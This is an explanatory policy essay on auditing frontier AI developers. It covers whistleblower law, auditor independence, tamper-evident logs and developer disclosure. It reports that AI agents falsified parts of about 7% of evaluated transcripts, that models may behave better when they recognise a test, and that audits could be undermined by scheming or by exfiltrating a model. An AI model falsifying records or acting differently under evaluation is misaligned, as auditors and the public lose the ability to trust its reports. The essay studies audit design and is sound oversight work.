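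Under California's SB 53, frontier developers may not stop "covered employees" from reporting a violation of the law or a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower every month, according to Tech Policy Press. Falsified safety results could count as a violation, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the computing logs might have to rely on other laws. San Francisco Public Press reports that an expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

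American federal law has no specific protection for AI whistleblowers. Employees of listed companies may have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which was still a bill in July 2026 and would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) warns that the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test frontier models, who are among the people most likely to notice falsified evidence.

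The European Union's protection is broader. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to anonymously report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the Commission's AI Office through an online tool, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors and suppliers' staff from retaliation.

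### Who assigns and pays the auditor

All these checks depend on an auditor who wants to find problems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Brundage and colleagues think a ban on such payments is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

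METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had also invited it, and developers still choose their evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Developers can also refuse outside testing, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

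A public body could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, as researchers did with polluting factories in Gujarat. Auditors would then gain nothing by pleasing a developer. They would still need the power to demand records, because a developer could deceive even an independent auditor who had an incomplete list. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposes audit requirements for frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues.

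### What auditors can't yet detect

Brundage and colleagues designed only their two higher assurance levels to deal with deliberate deception, and in January 2026 they considered neither feasible. Part of the difficulty is that actions that use little computing time can matter a great deal, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model out of the building on a USB stick.

Tamper-evident logs would help. In a simple version, each new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, and the auditor regularly receives a copy of the latest fingerprint. If someone later edits or deletes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. But the logs can't reveal a run that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start.

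A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that it followed an agreed procedure while keeping its model private, but these proofs still need too much computing power for practical use at scale. Researchers have also tested a secure system in which the developer can't see the auditor's questions and the auditor can't see the model, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

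Until such tools are ready, auditors can discourage companies from withholding evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. In the reconciliation example, the auditor could treat the 3,000 unexplained hours as failed test runs.

The model itself may also produce false evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could undermine audits through sophisticated scheming. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

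### How far the comparison with implants goes

Some frauds should be easier to catch in AI than in implants. A laboratory has to cut an implant open to test its gel, and the next implant may contain something else, whereas an auditor can test exact copies of a model hundreds of times. PIP's workers could mix a batch of gel without leaving any record, but computers usually log test runs automatically. A developer that wants to hide a run may have to alter records in several systems and may miss one.

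However, AI developers change their models much more often than PIP changed its implants, and their own administrators can edit ordinary logs. Independent auditors are scarce, and Tech Policy Press points out that they often need data and computing power that private companies control.

Silicone also doesn't change when a laboratory examines it, but Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Even an honest developer could then give an auditor complete and accurate records of misleading tests.

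An auditor may also have more evidence than people can read. One person could have read PIP's invoices, but the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were far too long for three people to get through. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. Using another company's model for part of the work would reduce this risk, but OpenAI might object to sending its confidential records to a competitor.

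### Would suspicion make developers less open?

Developers often share information voluntarily, and an auditor who treats them as possible frauds may make them stop. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about recent hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them. California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A company that expects hostile questions after disclosing an incident might not disclose the next one.

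METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data, which they might not have received if they had begun by accusing the company of hiding data.

Financial auditors routinely write to banks to confirm their clients' balances, even when they trust the clients. If every frontier developer similarly had to reconcile its computing time, a request for the figures wouldn't imply that the auditor suspected fraud. Honest developers would also benefit, because customers currently can't easily tell complete test records from a competitor's selected ones.

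The objection is much stronger for voluntary investigations than for legally required audits. A developer can decline to invite investigators back after an unwelcome investigation, so those with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. Lawmakers could require record-keeping and regular audits while reducing penalties for companies that promptly report their own problems. Developers would still have a reason to be open, and auditors wouldn't have to soften their questions to be invited back.
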